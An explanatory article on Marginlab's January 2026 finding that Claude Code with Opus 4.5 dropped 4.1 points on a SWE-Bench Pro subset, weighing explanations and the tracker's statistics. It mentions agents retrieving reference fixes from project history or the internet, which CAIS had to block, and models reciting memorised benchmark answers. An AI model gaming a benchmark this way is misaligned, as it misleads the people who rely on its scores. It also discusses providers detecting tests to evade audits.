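# Marginlab's January 2026 report that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had declined

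## What Marginlab measured and what it reported

Claude Code is a program that writes and edits software from requests in plain English. Anthropic, the AI company that sells it, runs it on large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Marginlab's report concerned the model Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. That day, Willison (2025) described the release in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* as an attempt to win back the lead in coding from OpenAI and Google.

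In late January 2026 Marginlab, an independent group that tests Claude Code every day, reported that the share of test tasks Claude Code completed with Opus 4.5 had fallen by 4.1 percentage points. Marginlab called the fall statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. It found no significant change in a parallel test of Codex, OpenAI's rival product.

Many people were ready to believe Marginlab's result because users had long suspected AI companies of quietly weakening their models after launch to save money. The result drew 760 points and hundreds of comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and the reader site frontpage has preserved the thread. Some commenters felt that Opus 4.5 had slipped back a whole generation, while others who used Claude Code all day thought it was improving. These commenters were relying on impressions, whereas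 Marginlab had a measurement. The conclusions that measurement can support depend on which program ran, on which tasks, how often, and against what standard.

### Model, harness and serving stack

A coding agent carries out a task itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. When asked to fix a crash, the agent searches the project's files, opens the ones likely to be relevant, edits them, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

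The *model* is the trained network, here Claude Opus 4.5. It produces only text, so it cannot open a file itself, but it can write a request to open one in a format that another program recognises. That program is the *harness*, which also supplies the model's instructions, tools and context. Claude Code is a harness, and so is Codex CLI, the OpenAI program that Marginlab also tested.

The harness, which runs on the user's computer, works through a task in a loop. It sends the provider its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and a record of everything done so far. The provider's *serving stack*, the hardware and software that run the model, computes a reply and returns it. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything again. This may happen dozens of times before the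 agent stops.

Anthropic controls all of these parts and can change one without changing the others. A new release of Claude Code might reword the standing instructions or alter a tool while the model stays the same, and a fault in the serving stack can spoil the output of a good model. Users can't tell these causes apart, because in each case they see only that the agent did a bad job.

The harness alone can change a model's score considerably. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran the same OpenAI models in two harnesses, Codex CLI and Terminus-2. Terminus-2 gives a model a bare command line and no special tools. GPT-5.4 completed 50.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex CLI. For GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, the figures were 37.4% and 52.1%, a gap of nearly 15 points. These results make a harness change a plausible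 cause of Claude Code's 4.1-point drop, but they don't prove that an update caused it, because swapping one harness for another is a far bigger change than updating Claude Code from one release to the next.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Marginlab took its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 real software projects. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, introduced the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* in September 2025. Anyone can download 731 of the tasks. Scale AI keeps another 858 private so that it can check later whether models have become suspiciously good at the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-up companies.

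The tasks come from each project's own history. Programmers save their work in steps called commits, and Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits that together captured the solution to a problem. They divided the changes in the newer commit into new or altered tests and everything else, which serves as the reference solution. The agent receives the code from the older commit and a written description of what the project needs, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

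To grade a patch, a computer applies it and runs two groups of tests that the agent does not get to see. The fail2pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The pass2pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against patches that fix the problem but break something else. A patch must pass every test in both groups to succeed, and there is no partial credit.

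One of the tasks in the paper comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to give every published book its own web page. Open Library searched Amazon and one other database for missing book details, and the agent must add Google Books as a fallback. The task description lists requirements, some very specific. For example, if Google Books returns more than one result for a book's number, the program must log a warning and skip the book. The list also gives the exact name of a function that the agent has to write.

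Such details are included for the tests, since a test that calls a function by name will reject a correct solution in which the function has a different name. When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and the names, the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%. Much of the apparent skill on this benchmark therefore depends on how fully the description matches the hidden tests.

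SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding benchmark of 2024 and 2025. Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python, and 161 of them require changing only one or two lines. The public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial edits, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files.

Deng and colleagues also tried to deal with contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers during training. Their public tasks come only from projects under copyleft licences, which require people who build on the code to share their own work on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid such code when training commercial models.

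SWE-Bench Pro looked like the right benchmark to use in early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended it in place of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had examined 138 Verified tasks that its own model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It had also got several models to recite parts of the answers from memory, including Opus 4.5, which reproduced a programmer's comment from one reference solution word for word.

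The recommendation did not last the year. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of software engineers put the number at 249. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, cited an Open Library task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

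By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The paper by Deng and colleagues reports a score of exactly 23.3% for GPT-5 at a medium setting, with a spending limit of $2 per task. Without that limit, the best model they tested reached 43.6%. If OpenAI started its count from the limited run, part of the increase came from looser rules, and the figures somewhat overstate the progress.

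Other weaknesses have turned up. CAIS found that an agent with unrestricted command-line access could sometimes get the real fix from the project's saved history or the internet, and had to block both routes before it trusted its own results. Scale AI tests every model the same way for its official leaderboard, but it has fallen behind. When Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, checked on 14 September 2026, the leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or several other recent models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without a record of audits and of checks for leaked answers.

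Newer benchmarks try to prevent this problem. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks that working engineers wrote from scratch, with graders that give partial credit. Before release, each grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unmodified code zero.

The broken tasks damage Marginlab's result less than one might expect. Unlike a leaderboard, a tracker doesn't need a pass rate that is meaningful in itself. It only needs the pass rate on the same test, given repeatedly, to change when the product changes. A task that no correct patch can pass will fail every time, so it cannot cause a fall in the pass rate. It does waste a run, because only tasks that Claude Code sometimes passes can register a decline. Marginlab chose its own subset of tasks, so the share of broken ones may be higher or lower than 30%.

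### The daily test

The tracker's author posts on Hacker News as qwesr123 and signs Marginlab's blog as JB. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, which qwesr123 wrote to accompany the tracker after it moved to the next model, states that Marginlab has no affiliation with the companies whose models it tests. A September 2025 postmortem, in which Anthropic admitted that faults had degraded Claude's answers, prompted the project. Marginlab wanted an outside check that would catch the next such episode.

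Each day Marginlab tests the latest available release of Claude Code on 50 tasks from a subset of SWE-Bench Pro chosen to limit contamination. Each attempt at a task is one *run*. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, understood this to mean that Marginlab has a set of 50 tasks and does one run of each per day.

Marginlab runs the tests directly in Claude Code's command-line program, without a harness of its own. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article on the later version of the tracker, identifies this as the most important choice in the design. A custom harness could hide a fault in Claude Code or introduce one that customers would never encounter. However, because Claude Code changes whenever Anthropic updates it, a lower score could come from the model, the harness or the serving stack, and the score alone does not show which. One commenter asked Marginlab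 to record the Claude Code version number next to each result and to run a second series in a harness that never changed. Either would have made the January result much easier to interpret.

Each run ends as a pass or a fail, and in January the tracker showed only that. Early that month, a reader asked whether Marginlab also tracked subtler decline, such as slower work or higher token use (tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text). The author replied that this was planned. The later version also shows running time, tokens, cost and the number of times the agent used a tool.

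Marginlab then calculates the *pass rate*, the share of runs that passed, over the last day, seven days and thirty days. It compares each of these with a *baseline*, a reference pass rate, which was 58% in January. If the pass rate is below the baseline by more than a set amount, the *significance threshold*, the tracker marks the change as statistically significant. The threshold is largest for a single day and smaller for the longer windows, because luck tends to even out over more runs.

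The 58% baseline is specific to Marginlab's set-up. CAIS measured Opus 4.5 at 51.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported 51.6%. These lower figures do not show that Marginlab's Claude Code performed unusually well, because Marginlab used a chosen subset of the tasks and CAIS used a different harness.

Marginlab limited the test to fifty runs a day because of cost. In the early-January discussion on frontpage, the author explained that Marginlab used a $200-a-month subscription. The same work through the API, the service that charges developers for each token, would have cost an estimated $100 to $150 a day, or $2 to $3 a run and $3,000 to $4,500 over thirty days. The author hoped to do more runs but found the expense hard to justify. Because the test ran on a subscription, the results describe what a subscriber received and don't directly measure what API customers received.

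### The readings of 29 January

The plotted results begin on 8 January 2026. About a day later, the author posted a link to the tracker on Hacker News, where it received three points and drew interest from one reader. The author told that reader that the daily figures were still too uncertain to be of much use and recommended the weekly ones.

The second post, which drew the most attention, appeared nearly three weeks after the first, on about 29 January, the date of the tracker's last update. It reported a statistically significant drop. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in the discussion that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January.

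Marginlab could not have picked its starting date of 8 January at the end of the month, after seeing the decline. The earlier post links to the same tracker at the same address and shows that the project was public within about a day of the first plotted result. One commenter had suspected that Marginlab chose the date because it was a high point, from which any later result would look like a decline, since Opus 4.5 had been out since November.

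The table below shows the tracker's readings on 29 January. The web page now covers newer models, but these readings are recorded in accounts from the time. Hacker News commenters quoted the 58% baseline, the 50% daily reading and the daily threshold of 14.0 points, and the author's own post gave the monthly fall as roughly 4%. These figures all match the table.

| Window | Runs | Pass rate | Fall below the 58% baseline (points) | Significance threshold (points) | Significant? |
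|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 50% | 8.0 | 14.0 | No |
| Seven days | 250 | 53% | 4.8 | 5.6 | No |
| Thirty days | 655 | 54% | 4.1 | 3.4 | Yes |

The latest day shows the biggest fall in the table but is the furthest from statistical significance because it covers only 50 tasks. At the baseline rate, Claude Code would pass 29 of 50 on an average day. It passed 25, and daily results can easily vary by four tasks in either direction by chance. Over the thirty-day window, it passed about 353 of 655 runs, compared with about 380 expected at the baseline rate. A shortfall of 27 in that many runs is harder to attribute to chance, and it was enough to cross Marginlab's significance threshold.

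The three rows also overlap. The thirty-day window covers all 655 runs, including those in the seven-day window, which include the latest day's. The rows are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence that Claude Code had declined.

The thirty-day window held 655 runs, or about 13 full days of testing at 50 runs a day. The seven-day window similarly held five days' worth. The series was only 22 days old, counting both ends, so around two-fifths of the possible runs since 8 January are missing. Marginlab may have skipped whole days or lost some runs on many days.

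People repeating the result made two mistakes, both easy to make because the author's post described a drop of about 4% over the past month. The first was about the percentage. The pass rate fell from 58% to 53.9%, a drop of 4.1 percentage points, but about 7% of its former value. Of every 100 tasks that Claude Code would have completed at the baseline rate, it now failed about seven.

Marginlab compared the average pass rate over the last thirty days with a fixed baseline of 58%. One commenter assumed that the comparison was with the previous thirty days, which is a natural reading of "over the past month", but Marginlab had no plotted results from before 8 January. Because the baseline was fixed, the low average does not by itself show that the pass rate fell during the month. A steady decline through January would produce it, but so would one very bad week or a pass rate that stayed at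 54% throughout.

Marginlab's other tracker followed Codex CLI with the model gpt-5.2-high, where "high" is the *reasoning effort*, a setting that governs how much a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. That tracker showed no significant change over the same period. If a fault in Marginlab's own equipment had lowered Claude Code's results, it would probably have affected Codex too, to the extent that the two tests shared machines and tasks. This is some evidence of a real decline in Claude Code, but not strong evidence, because Marginlab also classed Claude Code's own seven-day reading as "no significant change" when the pass rate was 4.8 points below the baseline.

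## The competing explanations of the drop

Marginlab reported the drop but gave no cause, and commenters on Hacker News offered five explanations. Four would explain the lower pass rate, while the fifth would explain the complaints about Claude Code but not the score. More than one may be true, since a real fault can coincide with bad luck and with users who have grown harder to please.

### A cheaper model

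Many commenters suspected that Anthropic sometimes gave customers something cheaper than the Opus 4.5 it was selling them. According to bonoboTP, the worry was that Anthropic switched to a less capable version when demand was high or when it wanted to save money. Customers who ask for Opus should get it, bonoboTP wrote, or at least be told when they are getting a slightly dumber version. Another commenter, exitb, explained why a company might do this quietly. A provider short of machines can refuse requests or lower the quality so that each request takes less computing. Customers dislike both, but only the refusals are obvious to them.

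The method that came up most was *quantization*. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a provider might store in 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fit into 8 or 4 bits. The rounded model takes up a half or a quarter of the memory and often runs faster, so the same machines can serve more people, but its answers change slightly and may get worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on detecting substituted models, treats serving a 4-bit version in place of a 16-bit one as the form of cheating that matters for costs when the underlying model stays the same. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add that a provider could swap in a smaller model from the same family. They also note that a provider may have a more innocent motive for switching versions, such as sending requests to a less busy one when another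 is overloaded.

Anthropic could also reduce computation without changing the weights, by having the model think less before it acts. The commenter chrisjj considered this the most likely cause, arguing that Anthropic had promised not to downgrade the model but had promised nothing about thinking time. Marginlab was testing on a subscription, and another commenter, vidarh, pointed out that the subscription terms let Anthropic limit "model and feature usage" at its discretion once a customer passes certain caps.

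Some commenters saw this as a sales strategy. Trufa suggested that a company gives users plenty of computing power when it launches a model, then cuts back once it has won them over. dajonker added that gradual quantization would make the next release look like a bigger improvement than it was. Anthropic had a financial reason to economise. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in December 2025 the company expected a gross margin of 40% for the year, meaning that 40% of revenue would be left after the direct costs of providing the service. That was up from negative 94% in 2024, but ten percentage points below Anthropic's earlier goal.

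The same accusation returned in the spring, this time about Opus 4.6, the successor to the model in Marginlab's January report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was degrading Claude on purpose, which Anthropic denied. OpenAI's revenue chief had claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough capacity. An analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, found that between late February and early March Claude had stopped reading several files before making a change and had begun to edit almost at once. Laurenzo linked this to shallower thinking.

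If Anthropic had made a permanent switch, the pass rate should drop suddenly and stay down. Gradual quantization would produce a slow decline that ends with the next release. Switching in response to load would produce dips at busy hours, which several commenters believed they had noticed. F7F7F7 found Claude poor from 1 p.m. until 8 or 9 p.m. US Eastern time, and fine at night and on weekends. embedding-shape, writing from Europe, got worse answers in the afternoon as Americans woke up, but acknowledged that their own tiredness might have been the cause. A tracker that tests at the same hour each day would miss this pattern. If Claude were thinking less, it should also use fewer tokens per run, a figure that Marginlab's tracker did not yet display in January.

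### The square-wave argument

The most detailed case against the theory that Anthropic had switched to a cheaper model came from antirez, who based it on the shape of Marginlab's graph. If Anthropic needed its chips to train the next model, antirez reasoned, the obvious substitute for Opus 4.5 was Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The pass rate should then fall sharply to Sonnet's level and jump back when Opus returned, so the graph would alternate between two flat levels. Marginlab's graph instead showed a small fall that fluctuated. antirez wanted Marginlab to test Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks so that readers could see whether Opus's pass rate ever fell that low.

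make3 replied that Anthropic had subtler options than swapping one model for another. It could adjust quantization, thinking time or other settings with the load in order to keep response times steady. The score would then oscillate much as it did on the graph, especially if Marginlab did not test at the same time every day. Another commenter, littlestymaar, objected to antirez's description of the fall as too small, and asked what the standard for "too small" was when Marginlab had published a significance test.

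Cai and colleagues describe a kind of substitution that would leave no square wave at all. The provider sends a random share of requests to the cheaper model, so customers receive a mixture. If a provider did this with whole runs, and *p* were the share of runs that got the real model, the expected pass rate would be:

*p* × (real model's pass rate) + (1 − *p*) × (cheaper model's pass rate)

Suppose Opus 4.5 passes 58% of runs and the cheaper model passes 38%. Switching completely to the cheaper model would lower the score by 20 points, and if Anthropic turned the switch on and off for days at a time, the scores would form antirez's square wave. Sending one run in five to the cheaper model would give 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 38, or 54%, which is close to Marginlab's thirty-day figure. The square-wave argument therefore applies to complete switches but not to sending a small, steady share of runs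 to the cheaper model.

A provider might also recognise the test. GoatInGrey suggested that Anthropic could send Marginlab's prompts to an unaltered copy of the model, and mrandish recalled that graphics card makers had tuned their software to detect well-known benchmarks. Cai and colleagues also list this among the ways to evade an audit. It would keep the score level while ordinary customers got worse results, so it could explain complaints when the score had not dropped, but it could not explain the drop that Marginlab reported.

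### A change in Claude Code

turnsout thought the fall was "probably entirely down to subtle changes" in Claude Code's prompts and tools, and asked how else a huge, fixed model could get worse. Jcampuzano2 agreed that Marginlab might be measuring little more than Anthropic's constant rewording of Claude Code's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. There were already complaints about particular releases. stared linked to a report that Claude Code had declined with version 2.0.76, which had led some users to go back to 2.0.62.

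The most specific explanation came from xnorswap, who suspected a change to Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent works out an approach before it edits anything. When the plan was ready, the default option had been to proceed. Anthropic had changed it to clear the context first, which discards everything the agent has read and leaves it with only the written plan. xnorswap once chose this option by accident, and the agent lost track of a clarifying question that it had not recorded in the plan. xnorswap expected many tasks to go much worse when permission prompts were turned off and the agent worked without stopping to ask. Others disagreed, including plexicle, who had long cleared the context by hand after planning and found that this almost always gave better results.

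A harness change can also lower a benchmark score without harming users. gpm suggested that Anthropic might have fitted its original prompt too closely to benchmarks. As the company learned how people really used Claude Code, it would rewrite the prompt to suit them, and the score would fall.

If a fault in the Claude Code harness caused the drop, it should begin with one release and end with another. In the discussion, Thariq, a Claude Code team member who posts as trq_, gave two dates for a harness fault, 26 and 28 January, which can be compared with Marginlab's daily results. The drop should also disappear when someone sends the same tasks straight to the model or runs them in an older version of Claude Code.

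Anthropic later published a clear example of this pattern in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), which traced a new round of complaints to three changes in its products and reported no effect on the API. One change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on 16 April after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, then removed it on 20 April after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Willison (2026), writing the day after Anthropic published its account, concluded that the complaints had a real basis but that the models themselves were not the cause.

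Another of the three changes shows how this explanation can overlap with the suspicion of cost-cutting. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on 7 April it changed it back. Anthropic said it had lowered the setting because long thinking made the program appear frozen. Nolan described the change as a way to save tokens, and many users took it as evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power. The setting was in the harness, but it made the model think less. A graph of pass rates could show when such a change was made, but not the motive for it.

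Commenters who used the API reported different results. acuozzo said that switching to it with the same prompt fixed the problem immediately, and argued that Anthropic had little incentive to hold back a service that charges by the token. jampa was already using the API and still saw Claude give up, once proposing to delete a whole feature to fix a bug in one line. Neither account shows whether the harness was at fault, because a customer can run Claude Code itself through the API. Changing only the payment method tests whether subscribers get worse service, while testing the harness requires removing it or holding its version fixed.

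### An accidental fault in the serving stack

A provider can also degrade a model by accident. When turnsout asked about a fixed model, gpm pointed to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, which described software bugs that had damaged Claude's output. One bug, embedding-shape noted, sometimes made Claude drop the best next token. The weights were intact, but the software that turned the model's calculations into text had errors.

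Anthropic had dealt with several such faults the previous summer. Willison (2025) noted on 30 August that a botched upgrade had degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, between 25 and 28 August, and had also affected Opus 4.0. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record on its status page, shows that the company had traced further complaints to their causes by 12 September, when it added that one of the faults had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

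Some faults might appear only when servers are busy. To save time, a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and it may use different code for large batches than for small ones. embedding-shape suggested that an error in only the large-batch code could make answers worse at busy times, even if nobody had chosen to lower their quality. awestroke reported stray text at busy times that seemed to come from someone else's session, and suspected a bug in how the servers handled many requests at once. Other commenters pointed out that batching can make answers vary from one attempt to the next without making them worse on average. Batching would therefore explain a decline only if the code also contained an error.

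A serving fault should affect only some machines. Anthropic's models run on several kinds of hardware and through more than one cloud company, and persedes had heard that during recent outages the models on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI, suffered less than those elsewhere. Running the same tasks on each platform would test for such a fault. Marginlab had one stream of results from one subscription, so its score would fall only to the extent that its own requests reached the faulty machines.

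OpenAI had run that kind of test on its own systems three months earlier, after similar complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team ran evaluations on every type of hardware it used, found slightly worse results on some older machines and stopped using those machines. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a tracker with fifty runs a day could easily have missed it.

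### Chance

Opus 4.5 can give different answers to the same task because the serving stack usually uses some randomness when it picks each token from the model's probabilities. A different token early in a task can send the agent to a different file and turn a pass into a fail. Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, thought much of the movement in Marginlab's results could come from the small daily sample. goldenarm liked the project but called the daily readings meaningless with a significance threshold of 14 points.

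Chance can mislead individual users in the same way. merlindru imagined a model that gets a prompt badly wrong 2% of the time. A user who happens to avoid those failures for a few weeks will come to expect flawless work, and will then mistake an ordinary run of bad luck for a decline. root_axis noted that people are notoriously bad at recognising randomness, even in coin flips.

If luck produced the January result, the gap should shrink as Marginlab collects more runs, because quadrupling the number of runs halves the typical error in the pass rate. Scores should also rise as well as fall, with no connection to Claude Code releases, busy hours or particular servers. Luck may also have raised the 58% baseline, in which case later scores would fall below it without any change in the product.

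### Rising expectations

BoorishBears, who operates a consumer product built on a language model, was the person best placed to argue that users imagine declines. BoorishBears wrote that power users always say the model is getting worse, even when every available statistic shows otherwise. Several times, BoorishBears announced an improvement before it had reached the live product. Users "immediately flooded in with praise" that the missing performance had returned, although they were still using the same system they had been complaining about.

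BoorishBears did not think these users were simply making things up. Someone who repeats "the same task" a month later may be working in a codebase that has grown more complex. A cautious user may include helpful hints early on and later drop them without noticing. Conversations also grow longer as people get used to the tool, and long contexts can reduce a model's performance. OpenAI found some support for this in its Codex inquiry. According to Tibo, users were connecting more external tools over time, and more sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. In evaluations, results got worse with each compaction in a session.

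Other commenters put more weight on psychology. eli compared the pattern to the "honeymoon-hangover effect", in which early enthusiasm gives way to disappointment as flaws become familiar. Unusually bad failures are also easier to remember than routine successes. jerf objected that learning what a model is good for should improve the experience, because the user stops giving it unsuitable work.

Topfi had tried to remove these effects with a private set of coding tasks. Each test starts from a fresh codebase and gets harder, up to tasks that no model Topfi had tried could complete. Topfi built it partly because models had seemed to get worse during a project when the project was actually getting harder. In the week of Marginlab's report, Opus 4.5 got as far as it had in December. But Topfi noticed a repeatable decline outside coding, starting in the third week of January. When asked for combinations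 of materials for bags with a specified base fabric, Claude kept suggesting combinations with a different base, even when its written reasoning contained the right answer.

The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* covered an earlier wave of complaints that Claude had got worse, which began with a popular Reddit post and echoed complaints about ChatGPT the year before. In his August 2025 note, Willison observed that such complaints are often unfounded, although he was writing about one that proved correct. BoorishBears acknowledged that dismissing them all is risky, because an operator sometimes does damage the harness by accident, and the usual stream of complaints then makes the genuine ones hard to notice.

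If rising expectations explain the complaints, people should keep complaining whether or not the score falls, and they should also report improvements that never happened. Scores on a fixed set of tasks should not decline. Marginlab's tasks do not become more ambitious from day to day, and earlier successes do not affect how its hidden tests score new results, so rising expectations alone cannot explain the 4.1-point fall.

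### Where the explanations part

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Cheaper model or less thinking | A lasting fall, a slow slide or dips at busy hours; fewer tokens per run if the model thinks less |
| Change in Claude Code | A fall that starts and ends with a release and disappears when the model is tested directly |
| Fault in the serving stack | Falls on some servers or cloud platforms but not others |
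| Chance | A gap that fades as runs accumulate and follows no release, hour or server |
| Rising expectations | Complaints that continue whatever the score does, with no decline on fixed tasks |

These explanations differ on whether the drop is larger than chance would produce, whether the Claude Code fault of 26 to 28 January caused it, and whether Anthropic was serving a weaker model, by choice or by accident. They also differ on whether a score like Marginlab's tracks users' experience closely enough for either to confirm the other.

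## Is the drop larger than chance would produce?

The drop is slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce if Claude Code's normal pass rate on Marginlab's tasks was exactly 58%. In that case, chance alone would produce a fall of 4.1 points or more over 655 runs about one time in fifty. But if Marginlab estimated the 58% from a few hundred runs, chance could easily account for the whole fall. Marginlab's method for arriving at the 58% is unclear, and this matters more than commenters' other statistical objections.

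### Why identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much a coding agent's benchmark score varies by chance. The researchers tested three models in two harnesses each, at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Each of the twelve set-ups attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. A set-up's best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though the researchers changed nothing between rounds.

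The model Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in one of the harnesses even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness because the model always picks the most likely token. Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server batches requests, and they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a framework for building websites, produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one proposed searching for a particular piece of code, while the other proposed checking Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

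The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points doesn't apply directly to Marginlab's tests, which used a different model, a different harness and a much smaller set of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that the range is not universal, and that anyone interpreting a difference of that size should first estimate the spread in their own tests.

### How much luck to expect

A run either passes or fails, so it can be treated as a *Bernoulli trial*, which works like the toss of a weighted coin. Call the chance of a pass *p*. Over *n* runs, the measured pass rate will typically miss the true one by an amount called the *standard error*:

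√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI researchers to report the standard error with every benchmark score. At the time, companies usually put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

For Marginlab's thirty-day window, *p* is 0.58 and *n* is 655, so the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) = 0.0193, or 1.93 percentage points. The same formula gives 3.12 points for the 250 runs in the seven-day window and 6.98 points for a single day.

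The fall of 4.1 points is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. A one-sided test, which counts only falls, gives a p-value of about 0.02. A two-sided test, which also counts rises of the same size, gives about 0.03, or nearer 0.04 with exact binomial probabilities instead of the usual bell-curve approximation. All of these are below the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

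The chance that Marginlab's alert was false depends partly on how often Claude Code really gets worse, which nobody outside Anthropic knows, so a p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean that chance was 2%. The size of the decline is also uncertain. If the baseline is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.9 points, so the data fit a barely noticeable decline about as well as a serious one.

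### How Marginlab seems to have set its thresholds

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* outlines the tracker's method, which treats runs as Bernoulli trials and flags a change when the p-value is below 0.05. It does not specify whether the test is one-sided or whether it allows for error in the baseline. The January thresholds help determine both, and the explanation below is reconstructed from them rather than taken from Marginlab.

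If the true pass rate is exactly 58%, the cutoff for each window is the largest number of passes for which the chance of getting that many or fewer is at most 5%. For a single day of 50 runs, the cutoff is 22, because the chance of 22 or fewer passes is 3.2% and the chance of 23 or fewer is 5.8%. Twenty-two passes is a rate of 44%, which is 14.0 points below the baseline, the same threshold that Marginlab published.

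| Runs | Most passes that would trigger an alert | Chance of this at 58% | Calculated threshold (points) | Published threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 3.2% | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 250 | 131 | 4.2% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 655 | 358 | 4.5% | 3.3 | 3.4 |

A two-sided test would give thresholds of 16.0, 6.4 and 4.0 points, which fit much worse. The thresholds for Opus 4.6 also seem to come from a one-sided test. They were 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. If the baseline for that model was 55.8%, the one-sided calculation gives 13.8, 4.7 and 2.2.

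The thresholds also suggest that Marginlab treated its baseline as exact. An allowance for baseline error would be the same size in every window, so the threshold would shrink more slowly than the standard error as the number of runs grows. But Marginlab's threshold is 4.1 times smaller for 655 runs than for 50, while the standard error is only 3.6 times smaller.

Claude Code passed 353 of the 655 runs, so five or six more passes would have prevented the alert. The 353 passes would also have met the stricter two-sided standard, which allows at most 354, by one run.

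### Where the 58% came from

A commenter on Hacker News asked what made Marginlab's chosen level a suitable baseline. The question deserved more attention than it got, because if the 58% is itself a measurement, it has a standard error of its own. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is then:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*))

Here *m* is the number of runs used to calculate the baseline. The table shows how the January result would change with *m*, assuming the baseline runs were separate from the 655 in the thirty-day window.

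| Runs behind the baseline | Standard error of the fall (points) | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact baseline | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3,700 | 2.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 3.7 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

For the fall to be significant, Marginlab would have needed a baseline of about 1,000 runs in a one-sided test, or about 3,700 in a two-sided one. At its usual 50 runs a day, those would take about 20 and 74 days. Opus 4.5 was released only 45 days before the first plotted result, so Marginlab could have collected 1,000 runs beforehand but not 3,700. It never plotted any such earlier results. The 58% baseline is also exactly what 29 passes in 50 runs would give. A longer average could round to the same number, but the match suggests that the baseline may have come from a single day.

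If Marginlab took the baseline from the first days of its plotted series, the same runs would appear in both the baseline and the data compared with it. In that case, Marginlab should have compared the early runs with the later ones.

Even a large baseline can be affected by changes in how a model is hosted. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every agent they tested and the name of every model, but they could not control the host's build, load or routing of requests. These could all change during the study, and the measurements of random variation include any such changes. Marginlab's baseline would similarly reflect the conditions on Anthropic's servers while Marginlab measured it, so it may not represent a typical month.

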